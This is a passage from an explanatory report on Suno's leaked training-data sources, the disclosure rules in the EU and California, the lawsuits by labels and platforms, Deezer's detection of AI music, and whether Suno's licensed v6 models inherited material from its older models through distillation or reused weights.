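Developers use the form to report the amount of audio in one of three ranges: under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to one million, or over one million. The nine datasets in the leak total 381,813 hours, which would fall in the middle range. Developers must also describe their scraping programs, including whether these respected paywalls and CAPTCHAs, and list the top 10% of all the domains they scraped, measured by the size of the content.

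The 10% rule suits a developer that has scraped thousands of websites. Suno's leaked list suggests it scraped about seven, and 10% of seven is less than one. The Commission would presumably expect Suno to name at least YouTube, the largest, but Suno could argue that it need not list Pond5 or Deezer.

Suno would probably have had to name the Barcelona dataset of Jamendo music. Developers must name any free, downloadable dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public datasets they used for that type of data. Suno's 3,726 hours from Jamendo would exceed that share unless its public audio datasets totalled more than 124,200 hours. The dataset counts as public even though its licence forbids commercial use, because the disclosure form treats availability and permission separately.

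For licensed music, a developer has to say only that it has licences and what type of data they cover. Developers don't have to list individual works, which the Commission says would go beyond a "summary". The Commission recommends that developers tell owners, on request, whether they scraped a particular website. This would help a musician who hosts songs on a personal site but not one whose songs are on YouTube, because the answer would be yes for every musician there.

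It is doubtful that any of this applies to Suno. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text. Suno does not publish the size of its models, but a rough calculation is possible. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token. At MusicGen's 200 tokens a second and 204 seconds a file, Suno's 100 million files would come to:

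100,000,000 × 204 × 200 ≈ 4.1 trillion tokens

A model with four billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold in a single pass through the data. If trained on only the nine leaked datasets, it would need about 15 passes. Suno's newer models could well be above the threshold, though its early ones may have been below it.

The second condition is harder to apply. Suno's songs contain sung words, which are arguably language in audio form, and Freshfields notes that the Commission sees the ability to generate speech as a strong sign of generality. But a model that performs only a narrow set of tasks is exempt even above the threshold, and the guidelines, quoted by PPC Land, give speech transcription as an example. Suno can argue that making songs is just as narrow. The Commission counts image generators as general-purpose even though they make only pictures, which weakens that argument.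 But the Commission listed images and video and left out music, so Suno has the stronger case for now. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

If the rule does apply, v6 needed a summary when it launched. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, but Suno retired its older models eleven months before that deadline, so the sources in the leak may never appear in an EU summary. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Suno's reported revenue of $300 million a year, 3% would be $9 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million.

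### What a musician could learn

The table compares Suno's current disclosure with the code and dataset totals that 404 Media published.

| Question | Suno's California disclosure | The leak |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the music come from? | Users and unnamed licensing partners | Nine named datasets, including YouTube Music, Pond5 and Deezer |
| How much was there? | Over 100 million audio files | 381,813 hours; 2,013,545 clips in one YouTube Music collection |
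| When did Suno collect it? | From 2023, still continuing | Code apparently from 2023 and 2024 |
| How did Suno get it? | From users and through partnerships | Proxies for YouTube; unclear for most other services |
| Was it under copyright? | It "may" be | Not stated, though most music on YouTube Music and Deezer is |
| What text came with it? | Descriptions of genre and type of music | Tags, and lyrics from Genius |
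| Which models used it? | Suno's "generative AI models", no versions named | Not stated |
| Was a particular song included? | No information | No song titles published |

Musicians with songs on YouTube Music can't learn anything about those songs from the disclosure, but the leak shows that Suno took a large amount of music from that service. The labels got far more information in court than either source provides, because they could search the audio itself.

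Jamendo's musicians are an exception, because the dataset given to the Barcelona researchers is public and musicians can search it for their own tracks. The leak did not reveal the titles in that dataset, but Suno very probably had nearly all of it, so it very probably had any given track listed there.

### The Atlantic's databases

A month before the leak, *The Atlantic* put the four datasets that Alex Reisner had found into a public tool that let musicians search by song. One dataset has 12 million tracks, another has nine million, and the other two have over 100,000 each, according to a passage from the *Atlantic* article that Currier (2026) reproduces.

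According to Interspace Music's *The Atlantic Launches AI Watchdog Tool to Check Songs in Training Data* (2026), Reisner assembled the datasets from research papers and sites where developers share data. According to AInauten's *The Atlantic created a searchable database of the music*, Google and Stability AI have confirmed in research papers that they used such datasets, but it is unclear who else did.

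The tool therefore lists songs without showing which company, if any, trained on them, whereas the leak identified the company but no songs. According to the tool's own page, a listed song may never have been used for training, and a missing song may be in some other dataset.

Many people overlooked that the list of songs in The Atlantic's search tool has no known link to Suno. One musician found 138 of her songs in the tool and wrote that Suno and Udio had used them, in a post collected by Backlist's *The Atlantic’s searchable Suno and Udio training-data database* (2026). She may be right, but the tool doesn't show it. Hypebeast's *Bad Bunny, Taylor Swift Among 21 Million Artists* called the findings "critical evidence" for the labels suing companies such as Suno. Given what is known, that is also wrong, because Universal and Sony had already found their recordings in Suno's own files and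 the list adds little to that.

The sizes don't suggest a link either. Suno's count of 2,013,545 YouTube Music clips doesn't match the size of any of the four datasets, although Suno could have downloaded part of a larger one. If the leaked files include lists of YouTube addresses, anyone could compare them with those in *The Atlantic*'s datasets, which might settle the question.

### Whether developers should have to disclose more

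The main argument for fuller disclosure is that owners cannot license their music, or object to its use, if they don't know that a developer has it. The table of Bark's training data, for example, gave Jamendo grounds to approach Suno about a licence. Musicians on Pond5 had no comparable information until the leak.

Naming Jamendo led to a lawsuit, so developers could conclude that they should disclose less. The risk of being sued is real and probably explains much of the vagueness in these documents, but it is a poor reason for the law to allow secrecy. A developer that names its sources has a good defence if training is fair use, and if it isn't, secrecy mainly protects the developer from claims it ought to face.

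The trade secrets argument deserves more weight. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013, saying that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. California replies that the required summaries are factual information about a product, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish.

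A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

Suno made a similar argument when it asked the Massachusetts court to seal the total number of its training files. Matthew Lee of the news site Inner City Press opposed the request, arguing that the number was in core court papers and mattered to the public (Wieduwilt, 2026, *Suno asks a federal court to seal the number of audio files*). AB 2013 largely avoids this dispute by letting developers give a range instead of an exact number.

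The argument for secrecy is stronger for detailed disclosures than for general ones. A list of songs and tags would help a rival, but naming YouTube as a source would give away almost nothing, because every competitor already knows it has a lot of music.

How hard it is to comply with a disclosure rule also depends on how much detail the rule requires. Goodwin (2025) warns that developers may struggle to document data scraped from many sources, some with no clear origin or licence. This is a fair objection to making them identify the owner of every song. But it hardly applies to making Suno name its sources, because its programmers had already recorded them in the code, with the hours of audio from each.

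Even without a published list, owners could find out whether individual songs are in the training data. A developer could let them check a recording against the data by audio fingerprinting, as Universal and Sony did through the court. Competitors could learn some of what the data contains by submitting thousands of songs, so the developer would need to check who owns each recording or limit the number of searches. Neither California nor the EU requires anything like this.

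## How YouTube, Deezer, the labels and musicians responded

Neither YouTube nor Deezer seems to have commented publicly on the leak, although both appear in the stolen code. Music Business Worldwide's report of 15 July quotes nobody from Genius, Shutterstock (which owns Pond5) or Bright Data either. Bright Data made its general statement about public information only after publishers sued it.

On 21 July, six days after 404 Media's article, Deezer published a press release on AI music. In it, Deezer named Suno as one of the generators its software can detect but did not mention the leak.

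### Reactions and older positions

Much of what the first news reports presented as reaction to the leak predated it. They quoted the RIAA's accusation that Suno had ripped songs from YouTube, which dates from the labels' motion of 19 September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add ‘Stream Ripping’ Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025) covered that motion. YouTube's closest statement to a response dates from April 2024, when its chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that using YouTube videos to train OpenAI's video generator would clearly break YouTube's terms.

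Before the leak, Deezer said in *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) that it was the only streaming platform to have signed a global statement opposing the unlicensed use of creative work for AI training.

On 16 July Paste cited objections to AI training by the singer SZA and the producer Kenneth Blume, but both had spoken before the leak. SZA was "certain" that AI models had learned from some of her unreleased songs, and she argued that the practice hurts Black artists most. The published extracts from Suno's files contain no song titles, so they can't confirm her claim about the unreleased songs.

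Also before the leak, Vince Valholla, who owns a small record label, found over 100 of his label's songs in *The Atlantic*'s search tool. *20 Million Songs Exposed in AI Training Data* quotes him as saying that until the major labels finish their lawsuits, "there's no way for artists or labels to fight back". Several publishers and musicians have since sued Suno without waiting for those lawsuits to finish.

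The clearest reactions to the leak itself came from anonymous commenters. TechRadar found that most were unsurprised, which is reasonable because Suno had admitted the practice almost two years earlier. One wrote on Reddit that "this is literally what every LLM in existence has done", while another called it "staggering theft". TechRadar selected these comments, so they don't show how common each view was.

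Some musicians are also angry with the labels. In the week of the leak, Warner asked a US court to dismiss a musicians' union's case over Warner's AI deals, according to Mixmag. The union says Warner made the deals "without compensation or credit" for the musicians on the recordings.

### Why the platforms have not sued

YouTube, Deezer and Genius usually don't own the music on their services. In the US, only someone who owns a copyright, or an exclusive right under it, can sue for infringement. A streaming service normally has a non-exclusive licence to play a song, so the owner can license the same song to its competitors. Jamendo did sue, but it claimed rights of its own in the dataset and some of the tracks.

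A platform without such rights can try to enforce its terms of service. X sued Bright Data, arguing that the company had accepted terms that banned scraping. Judge William Alsup dismissed the case in May 2024. ArentFox Schiff's *Can You Prevent AI From Scraping Your Website Data?* explains that X's terms left ownership of posts with its users. Alsup held that X could not use a contract to control the copying of other people's works, because this would conflict with copyright law.

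Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) describes Alsup's decision as arguably a big departure from earlier cases, in which courts asked only whether a contract claim included an element that a copyright claim did not. No appeals court appears to have reviewed the decision, so other judges are free to disagree. If they follow it, YouTube would have the same problem as X, because its terms also leave ownership with uploaders.

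Genius has already lost a similar case against Google. It suspected Google of copying lyrics from its site, so it hid a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in some of them, and the pattern turned up in Google's search results. Genius sued for breach of its terms of service. A federal appeals court in New York ruled against it in 2022 because Genius did not own the lyrics and its claim was really about copying. Genius would probably meet the same objection if it sued Suno.

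Record companies still see some value in these terms. In 2024 Sony asked streaming services, including Apple and Spotify, to forbid users from collecting its data, according to *Sony Music Accuses AI Developers of Copyright Violations*. Suno's own terms of 10 August 2026 similarly prohibit "recording or stream ripping" of the songs it generates, Music Business Worldwide reports.

Circumvention is a more promising claim for YouTube, because under section 1203 of US copyright law, "any person injured" by a violation of section 1201 can sue. Google, which owns YouTube, has tested this claim against SerpApi, a small company that runs automated searches on Google and sells the results. Google accused SerpApi of getting past SearchGuard, a system that uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to block automated programs.

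Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's complaint on 20 July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, she agreed that people other than copyright owners can sue. But section 1201 protects a technical measure only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that Google had not plausibly alleged that the people whose content appeared in its results had given it this authority.

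The judge permanently dismissed the claims over results with no copyrighted content but let Google revise its claims over licensed material, as PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* explains. Google added details of its licences in August. On 9 November she dismissed the remaining claims, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Schwartz's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) reports that Google had 21 days to amend its complaint, so the deadline would have been 30 November. It is unclear whether Google did so.

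Reddit has done better against SerpApi. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court allowed most of Reddit's circumvention claims against SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity to proceed. Reddit had described specific licence terms that required Google to protect Reddit's content. The court also rejected the argument that SearchGuard can't control access because people can read the same pages freely. It compared the system to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents.

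YouTube could use both parts of that reasoning against Suno. It should be able to prove the copyright owners' authority more easily than Google did, because the labels are themselves suing over the rolling cipher. Reddit's complaint listed proxies among the methods used to get past SearchGuard, along with programs disguised as ordinary browsers. This gives some support to a claim over Bright Data's proxies, if Suno used them to defeat a test and not just to spread out its requests.

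Google may have reasons not to sue Suno. Independent musicians have accused it of training its own music generator, Lyria 3, on their YouTube uploads without consent. Google replies that YouTube's terms give it a broad licence covering AI training, according to the OECD's *Google Sued Over Alleged Unauthorized AI Training on YouTube Music* (2026). Google could consistently argue that it has a licence and Suno does not, but a lawsuit would let Suno request evidence about how Google trained Lyria. The labels are also already paying to pursue the circumvention claim themselves.

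Deezer, as a French company, could try a claim under the EU's database right, which protects a collection that took substantial investment to assemble, even if its owner doesn't own the items in it. Deezer would have to show that Suno took a substantial part of its catalogue, or repeatedly took smaller parts in a way that harmed the investment. If the 12,287 hours are full songs, they amount to about 217,000 tracks, or roughly 0.2% of a catalogue of 100 million, which a court might not consider substantial.

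### Deezer's detection of AI music

Deezer has been identifying AI-generated songs since January 2025, before the leak. It began labelling them for listeners in June 2025 and leaves them out of its recommendations. AI tracks made up about 10% of daily uploads when Deezer started counting, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), and 28% by September 2025.

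The 2026 figures come from three Deezer announcements, made on 29 January (Deezer, 2026), in April (*AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026) and in July (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Month in 2026 | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60,000 | 39% | About 94,000 |
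| April | 75,000 | 44% | About 95,000 |
| June | 90,000 | Over 50% at peak | About 90,000 |

Uploads of other music barely changed, so AI music accounts for essentially all the growth. The 50% figure applies to the busiest days in June. The Next Web treated it as the share for the whole month, but the monthly share may have been slightly lower.

Deezer's detection software looks for traces, usually too faint to hear, that AI models leave in the sound. Some probably come from the last stage of a generator, where a network turns tokens back into a sound wave and can leave regular patterns in the frequencies. The traces differ between models, so Deezer can often identify which one made a song. They don't show what music the model was trained on, so the software would not help Deezer prove that Suno had used its catalogue.

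Deezer says the software misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. At June's volumes, it would miss about 180 AI tracks a day and wrongly flag at most nine human ones. The error rate could be higher for tracks from a new AI music model until Deezer has examples of that model's output.

Few people listen to these uploads. AI music accounts for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those were fraudulent in 2025. In a typical fraud, someone uploads thousands of songs and has bots play each of them a modest number of times, so that no single track attracts attention. Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent. In a month when AI music had 3% of streams and 85% of them were fake, genuine listening would be:

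3% × 15% = 0.45% of all streams

The labels rely on Deezer's upload figures in their dilution argument, but Suno can point to AI songs' very small share of real listening. The labels can answer that Deezer keeps AI songs out of its recommendations, so the share may be higher on services that don't. In July, Deezer said it would delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months.

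### YouTube's change to payouts

On 4 December 2026 YouTube announced that it would stop paying subscription royalties for fully AI-generated songs. Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's business with the recorded music industry, wrote in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026) that YouTube was "currently rolling out" the change. The affected songs can still earn advertising money, and musicians who use AI to help write or produce a song keep their subscription royalties. It is less clear how YouTube will treat someone who writes the lyrics and has Suno generate everything else.

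YouTube also began offering artists a tool that searches for AI imitations of their singing voices. Artists can ask YouTube to remove a match or leave it up, but they can't yet earn money from it, according to *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026). In YouTube's announcement, Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, called the payout change "a very meaningful step".

The change followed months of lobbying by music executives, and nothing suggests that the leak prompted it. Diab told the *Financial Times* that YouTube had seen a "huge influx" of low-effort music that was "pulling market share and money away from human artists", but that the financial impact on artists had not been significant so far (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was 'pulling money away from human artists'*).

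In the Suno case, the labels can cite the first of those remarks as evidence of harm, since it comes from a company that sees the payment data, and Suno can cite the second. The new policy may weaken the labels' case on dilution, because AI songs that earn nothing from the subscription pool can't reduce anyone else's share of it. But the policy doesn't stop those songs from competing for listeners' time or advertising money.

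Other services have gone further. Flynn reports that Tidal will ban fully AI-generated music from 9 December, while Spotify labels AI artists and limits how often it recommends them. Diab told Flynn that YouTube prefers to set limits and let new kinds of music grow.

### What listeners think

*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that about 80% of respondents wanted labels on AI music and 69% thought fully AI-generated songs threatened artists' livelihoods. The polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, which published the results on 17 November. Deezer sells detection software, so it benefits from demand for labels, but the support is too broad to dismiss for that reason.

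Survey respondents distinguished between AI as a tool and AI as a replacement for the artist. While 45% found it acceptable for a favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, 54% objected to the artist making a whole track with little human involvement. In Brazil, 61% considered AI a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries. In the United States, 37% did, down 17 points in a year.

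Interest in AI music had fallen before the leak, according to research by the data company Luminate described in Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (May 2026). About a third of people in that research were indifferent. In Wendel's results, 61% of streaming users would still listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once, down five points.

Many people already have fully AI-generated music in their libraries, perhaps without realising it. Three-quarters of streaming users in the survey thought their playlists contained none, but Deezer found at least one such track in the libraries of 57% of people who joined from other services in October. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different groups of people and a single track is enough for a library to count.

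The coverage includes few Suno users. The customers who spoke to 404 Media discussed the theft of their own data, and no user's opinion of the training data seems to have been reported. Suno kept growing after its admission in 2024. Many users may not have heard about the admission, and others may think that learning from existing songs is fair.

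## Suno's licensed v6 models and what they may owe to the older data

After the leak, Suno said it no longer used the stolen code. On 9 September 2026, it released its v6 models and began retiring all earlier ones. If v6 was trained only on licensed music, the recordings from YouTube Music and the other sources named in the leak no longer contribute to the songs Suno sells, but Universal and Sony say they still do.

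### What Suno trained v6 on

*Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) names Warner, BMG and the music distributor Believe as partners in developing the models but doesn't say what Suno trained them on. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Music Business Worldwide that Suno had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from its predecessors. He listed the sources as licensed music, "user data" and what the team had learned about users' tastes, and said that nothing came from Universal or Sony.

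At launch, the licensed music seems to have come mostly from Warner. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) mentions only Warner's music as licensed training data and reports that Suno was adding music from BMG and Believe. MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* includes BMG's recordings in the original data, but Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it had begun adding them, which fits Axios' account better. A developer can add music to a finished model by training it further, so v6 may keep changing.

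The term "user data" is disputed. Suno makes two versions of each song, and it told Music Business Worldwide that the term referred to data on which version users preferred, not to audio they had uploaded. This explanation doesn't mention the songs that Suno's older models generated. Suno's terms of service give it a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use those songs to improve its models.

Warner could have supplied only a small part of the 100 million audio files in Suno's California disclosure. If the disclosure describes v6, most of the files probably came from users or older models. However, Suno may be counting short excerpts, or songs that it used only to study people's preferences.

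### Consent and payment

Suno began sharing revenue with its partners on launch day, and the partners decide how to distribute it. In Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), Warner's chief executive promises the company's artists and songwriters a share of what Suno earns from subscribers. Neither Warner nor BMG has disclosed how much each person will get, according to MusicRadar.

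The opt-in scheme Shulman announced is for a later product, which will pay artists who choose to take part in "experiences" built around them. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* concludes that labels get paid now and artists only when that product arrives. This is a little harsh if Warner does pass on a share of the current revenue to artists. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie already lets fans remix his songs on Suno, but he told Axios he was still hoping for a way to make money from it.

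Agreeing to such a product is different from agreeing to training. Warner chose which recordings to hand over, and *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that neither company has disclosed how many there were or whether artists could opt out. According to CMS, the choice Warner promised its artists covers the use of their voices, names, likenesses and compositions in new songs. Believe has been clearer, saying that "artists who consent to participate will be compensated" (*Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”*, Complete Music Update, 2026).

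### The labels' reply

In their second suit, filed on 18 September, Universal and Sony call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". According to Schwarzkopp, they allege that Suno used "knowledge distillation", training a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned. In their account, the value of their recordings passed into the old models, then into the songs those models generated, and then into v6. They say this hides the infringement but does not cure it.

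The labels' evidence comes partly from Suno's statements. According to Schwarzkopp, Shulman said on a *Billboard* podcast that v6 builds on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions. Suno had also said that v6 learned from users' interactions with the service. The labels take those interactions to include generated songs as well as preferences, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026).

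Suno called the claims fundamentally flawed in fact and law. It said v6 had learned from licensed content, from interactions that included its community's contributions and preference signals, and from the team's own findings. *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) treats this as confirmation that Suno trained v6 on songs generated by its older models. The statement doesn't confirm that, because "contributions" could also mean lyrics or uploads. But "contributions" is a broader term than the "preference data" mentioned nine days earlier, and Suno has not clearly ruled out using generated songs.

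### Learning from an older model's songs

In the most direct form of distillation, the developer collects songs that the old model generated, pairs them with their prompts, and trains the new model on them as if they were ordinary recordings. The new model gradually learns to give each next sound about the same probability as the old one did. It can pick up general skills this way, such as imitating the sound of a gospel choir, along with any melody that the old model had memorised and repeated in those songs.

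Research on language models suggests that distillation passes on some memorised material, but much less than direct training does. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that distilled models memorised less than half as much text as models trained in the usual way. Models trained on an older model's finished text inherited more of the material that only the older model had memorised than models trained on its probabilities did. Training on an older model's finished songs would be closer to the first, riskier method.

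A model can also pass traits to another model through output in which nobody would notice them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points. If Suno did build v6 from scratch, this hidden transfer is unlikely. An audible melody in the training songs could still carry over, because any music model can learn it, whatever its starting point.

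### Learning from users' choices

Suno can also learn from users' choices between two songs. Typically, a developer trains a scoring model to predict these choices, then adjusts the song generator so that its output scores higher. The choices mainly reflect users' tastes, though users could choose only between songs the old model could make. A single choice contains very little information about any melody.

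Some developers skip the scoring model and train the generator directly on the preferred and rejected examples. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) found that a generator trained with a scoring model was less likely to memorise the examples than one trained on them directly. Suno's phrase "preference data" could describe either approach, and both require the developer to process the songs that people were choosing between.

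### Starting from the old weights

A developer can copy an old model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and continue training on new music, which saves a lot of computation. The new model then starts with everything the old one had memorised, and later training may not remove it.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) showed that language models can retain text from earlier training. After further training on only Haruki Murakami's novels, commercial models reproduced long passages from books by more than 30 other authors, so that text must already have been in their weights.

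If Brody's statement that Suno trained v6 from scratch is accurate, it rules this route out for the main model. The statement may not cover other components, so Suno could have kept an old codec, which turns sound into tokens, or old software for labelling recordings. A codec learns to compress sound in general, so it would probably carry over very little of any particular song.

### A worked example

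Suppose a hit has a chorus of ten notes. At each note, a model that has never processed the song gives the correct one a 20% chance, and an old model that has memorised it gives 90%. Their chances of producing the whole chorus are:

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 9.8 million

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If Suno trained v6 on enough of the old model's versions of this chorus, v6 could also approach 35%. If Suno instead built v6 from the old model's weights, v6 would start at 35%, and the figure would fall only as far as later training overwrote the memorized chorus.

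Users' choices would have a much smaller effect. Suppose people prefer the hit's chorus to an alternative 70% of the time. One common method, at its simplest setting, would multiply the new model's odds of producing that chorus by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, raising the chance from one in 9.8 million to one in 4.2 million. Developers often use a stronger setting that raises this factor to the tenth power. The chance would then be about one in 2,000, still far below 35%.

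The risk from generated songs depends on how often the old models reproduced a hit. GEMA needed up to 176 attempts in the Munich case, even using the original lyrics, and most users write about something else. But if only one generated song in a million contained a hit's chorus, 100 million songs would include about 100 copies of it, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

### The records that would settle it

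The labels could test the three routes with different records from Suno.

| Possible route | Evidence for the labels | Evidence for Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Older models' songs | Generated songs in v6's training files | A complete file list with a licensed source for every recording |
| Users' choices | Code that trains v6 on the preferred songs themselves | Code that uses the songs only to train a scoring model |
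| Old weights | A saved copy of an older model as the starting point | Logs showing that training began with random weights |

The audio fingerprinting that found the labels' recordings in the older data would help little here, because a generated song is a new recording. Software that detects AI music, like Deezer's, would work better for searching v6's files. But if Judge Saylor grants Suno's request to pause the second suit, the labels may have to wait a long time for those files.

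Outsiders can test v6 without access to training records by repeating GEMA's experiment with songs from Universal and Sony. If v6 produced a recognisable melody that was not in the prompt, Warner's catalogue alone would be hard to credit as the source, although a Warner artist may have recorded a cover. *Suno fait l’objet de deux nouvelles plaintes pour des imitations présumées* (Loupia, 2026) reports that two complaints from November allege that Suno still imitates Elvis Presley's voice and copies Eminem's lyrics despite blocking artists' names. Examples made with v6 would be the most informative, because Presley recorded for a label that Sony now owns, but press reports don't say which version the plaintiffs used.

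### Whether indirect learning would infringe

Even if the labels prove that v6 learned from older models' songs, that may not prove infringement. The "poisoned tree" metaphor comes from a rule of criminal procedure about illegally obtained evidence, and copyright law has no equivalent rule that makes everything derived from an infringing copy illegal. Nobody owns general knowledge of how music works, however a model acquired it.

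The labels have a particular difficulty because they own recordings, and under US law a generated song that only imitates a recording is not a copy of it. The labels do not appear to allege in the first suit that Suno's outputs infringe, a point Suno makes in its answer, which Music Business Worldwide covered. If the outputs are lawful, it is hard to see why training v6 on them would be unlawful. Publishers are in a better position because their rights cover the melody.

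The labels could still use v6 to argue for a stronger remedy. If the court finds the original training illegal, they could argue that Suno still profits from it through v6, so retiring the old models changed little. The second suit may be designed to support this argument. PayAuthors lists claims in that suit for infringement of newer and older recordings and for circumvention, but no separate claim for distillation.

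### Remedies

Deleting the files Suno took from YouTube and the other sources would stop it from training on them again but would not change any model already trained on them. Suno also can't simply delete them now, because parties to a lawsuit have to preserve evidence. In its settlement with authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, but not its models.

Retiring a model removes it from public use, but the company can still keep the weights and could in principle use them to generate songs for training new models. Suno has not said whether it has deleted the weights of its older models. The millions of songs that people made with those models also remain in circulation.

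A US court can order the destruction of infringing copies, and of equipment used to make them, as part of a final judgment. The labels would probably have to show that a model is itself a copy of their recordings or counts as such equipment. The Munich court accepted that Suno's models contained copies of songs, but under German law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models built with its users' pictures. The labels could cite that case as an example, but it was a privacy settlement and set no copyright precedent.

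An order to destroy v6 seems unlikely on the present evidence. Judges have to consider whether money would be enough and who else an injunction would hurt, and destroying v6 would cut off revenue it now earns for Warner and other rights holders. A court could more easily order the older models destroyed, because Suno has already stopped offering them.

Paying for past use is the most practical remedy. A settlement can both cover old copying and license future training, while a court could award damages and perhaps a continuing royalty. Neither requires working out how much of v6 came from a particular song, which may be impossible.

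Warner's settlement combines several of these measures. According to Axios, Suno agreed to shut down its original model and build a new one on fully licensed material. CMS reports that Suno would also introduce paid downloads, and Music Business Worldwide reports that the company has since capped how many songs subscribers can download each month. The financial terms are secret, including how much Suno paid for past training. The published terms do not show whether Suno had to delete Warner's recordings or the old weights.

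### Business after the leak

The leak evidently didn't stop BMG or Believe from partnering with Suno. BMG signed in August, and Suno announced the Believe deal on 8 September, although in April Believe had blocked the distribution of music made with Suno. The leak probably didn't prompt v6, because eight months before 404 Media's article, Suno had promised to introduce licensed models and retire the old ones.

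Universal and Sony are willing to license music to AI companies. Both have agreements with the start-up Klay Vision, according to CMS. Complete Music Update suggests that Universal stays away from Suno because it wants fans to remix music inside a "walled garden", a service that doesn't let them download the results. Udio accepted that model, but Suno wants to offer such remixes alongside its general song generator. Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, was already arguing for "open studios, not walled gardens" in February, before the leak.

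It is too early to tell whether Suno lost any users because of the leak. The totals Axios reported in September can't show this, because the revenue figure dates from February and a lifetime count of users doesn't fall when people leave. Measuring any effect would require Suno to publish monthly users or cancellations since July.

Suno's last known funding round closed in June, before the breach became public, so its valuation does not reflect the leak. Suno had known about the breach since November, but it is not public whether it told the investors. The clearest effect so far is legal, as several publishers have used the leaked code in their complaints. The Canadian rights society SOCAN also sued, on 2 September, but may have had other reasons.
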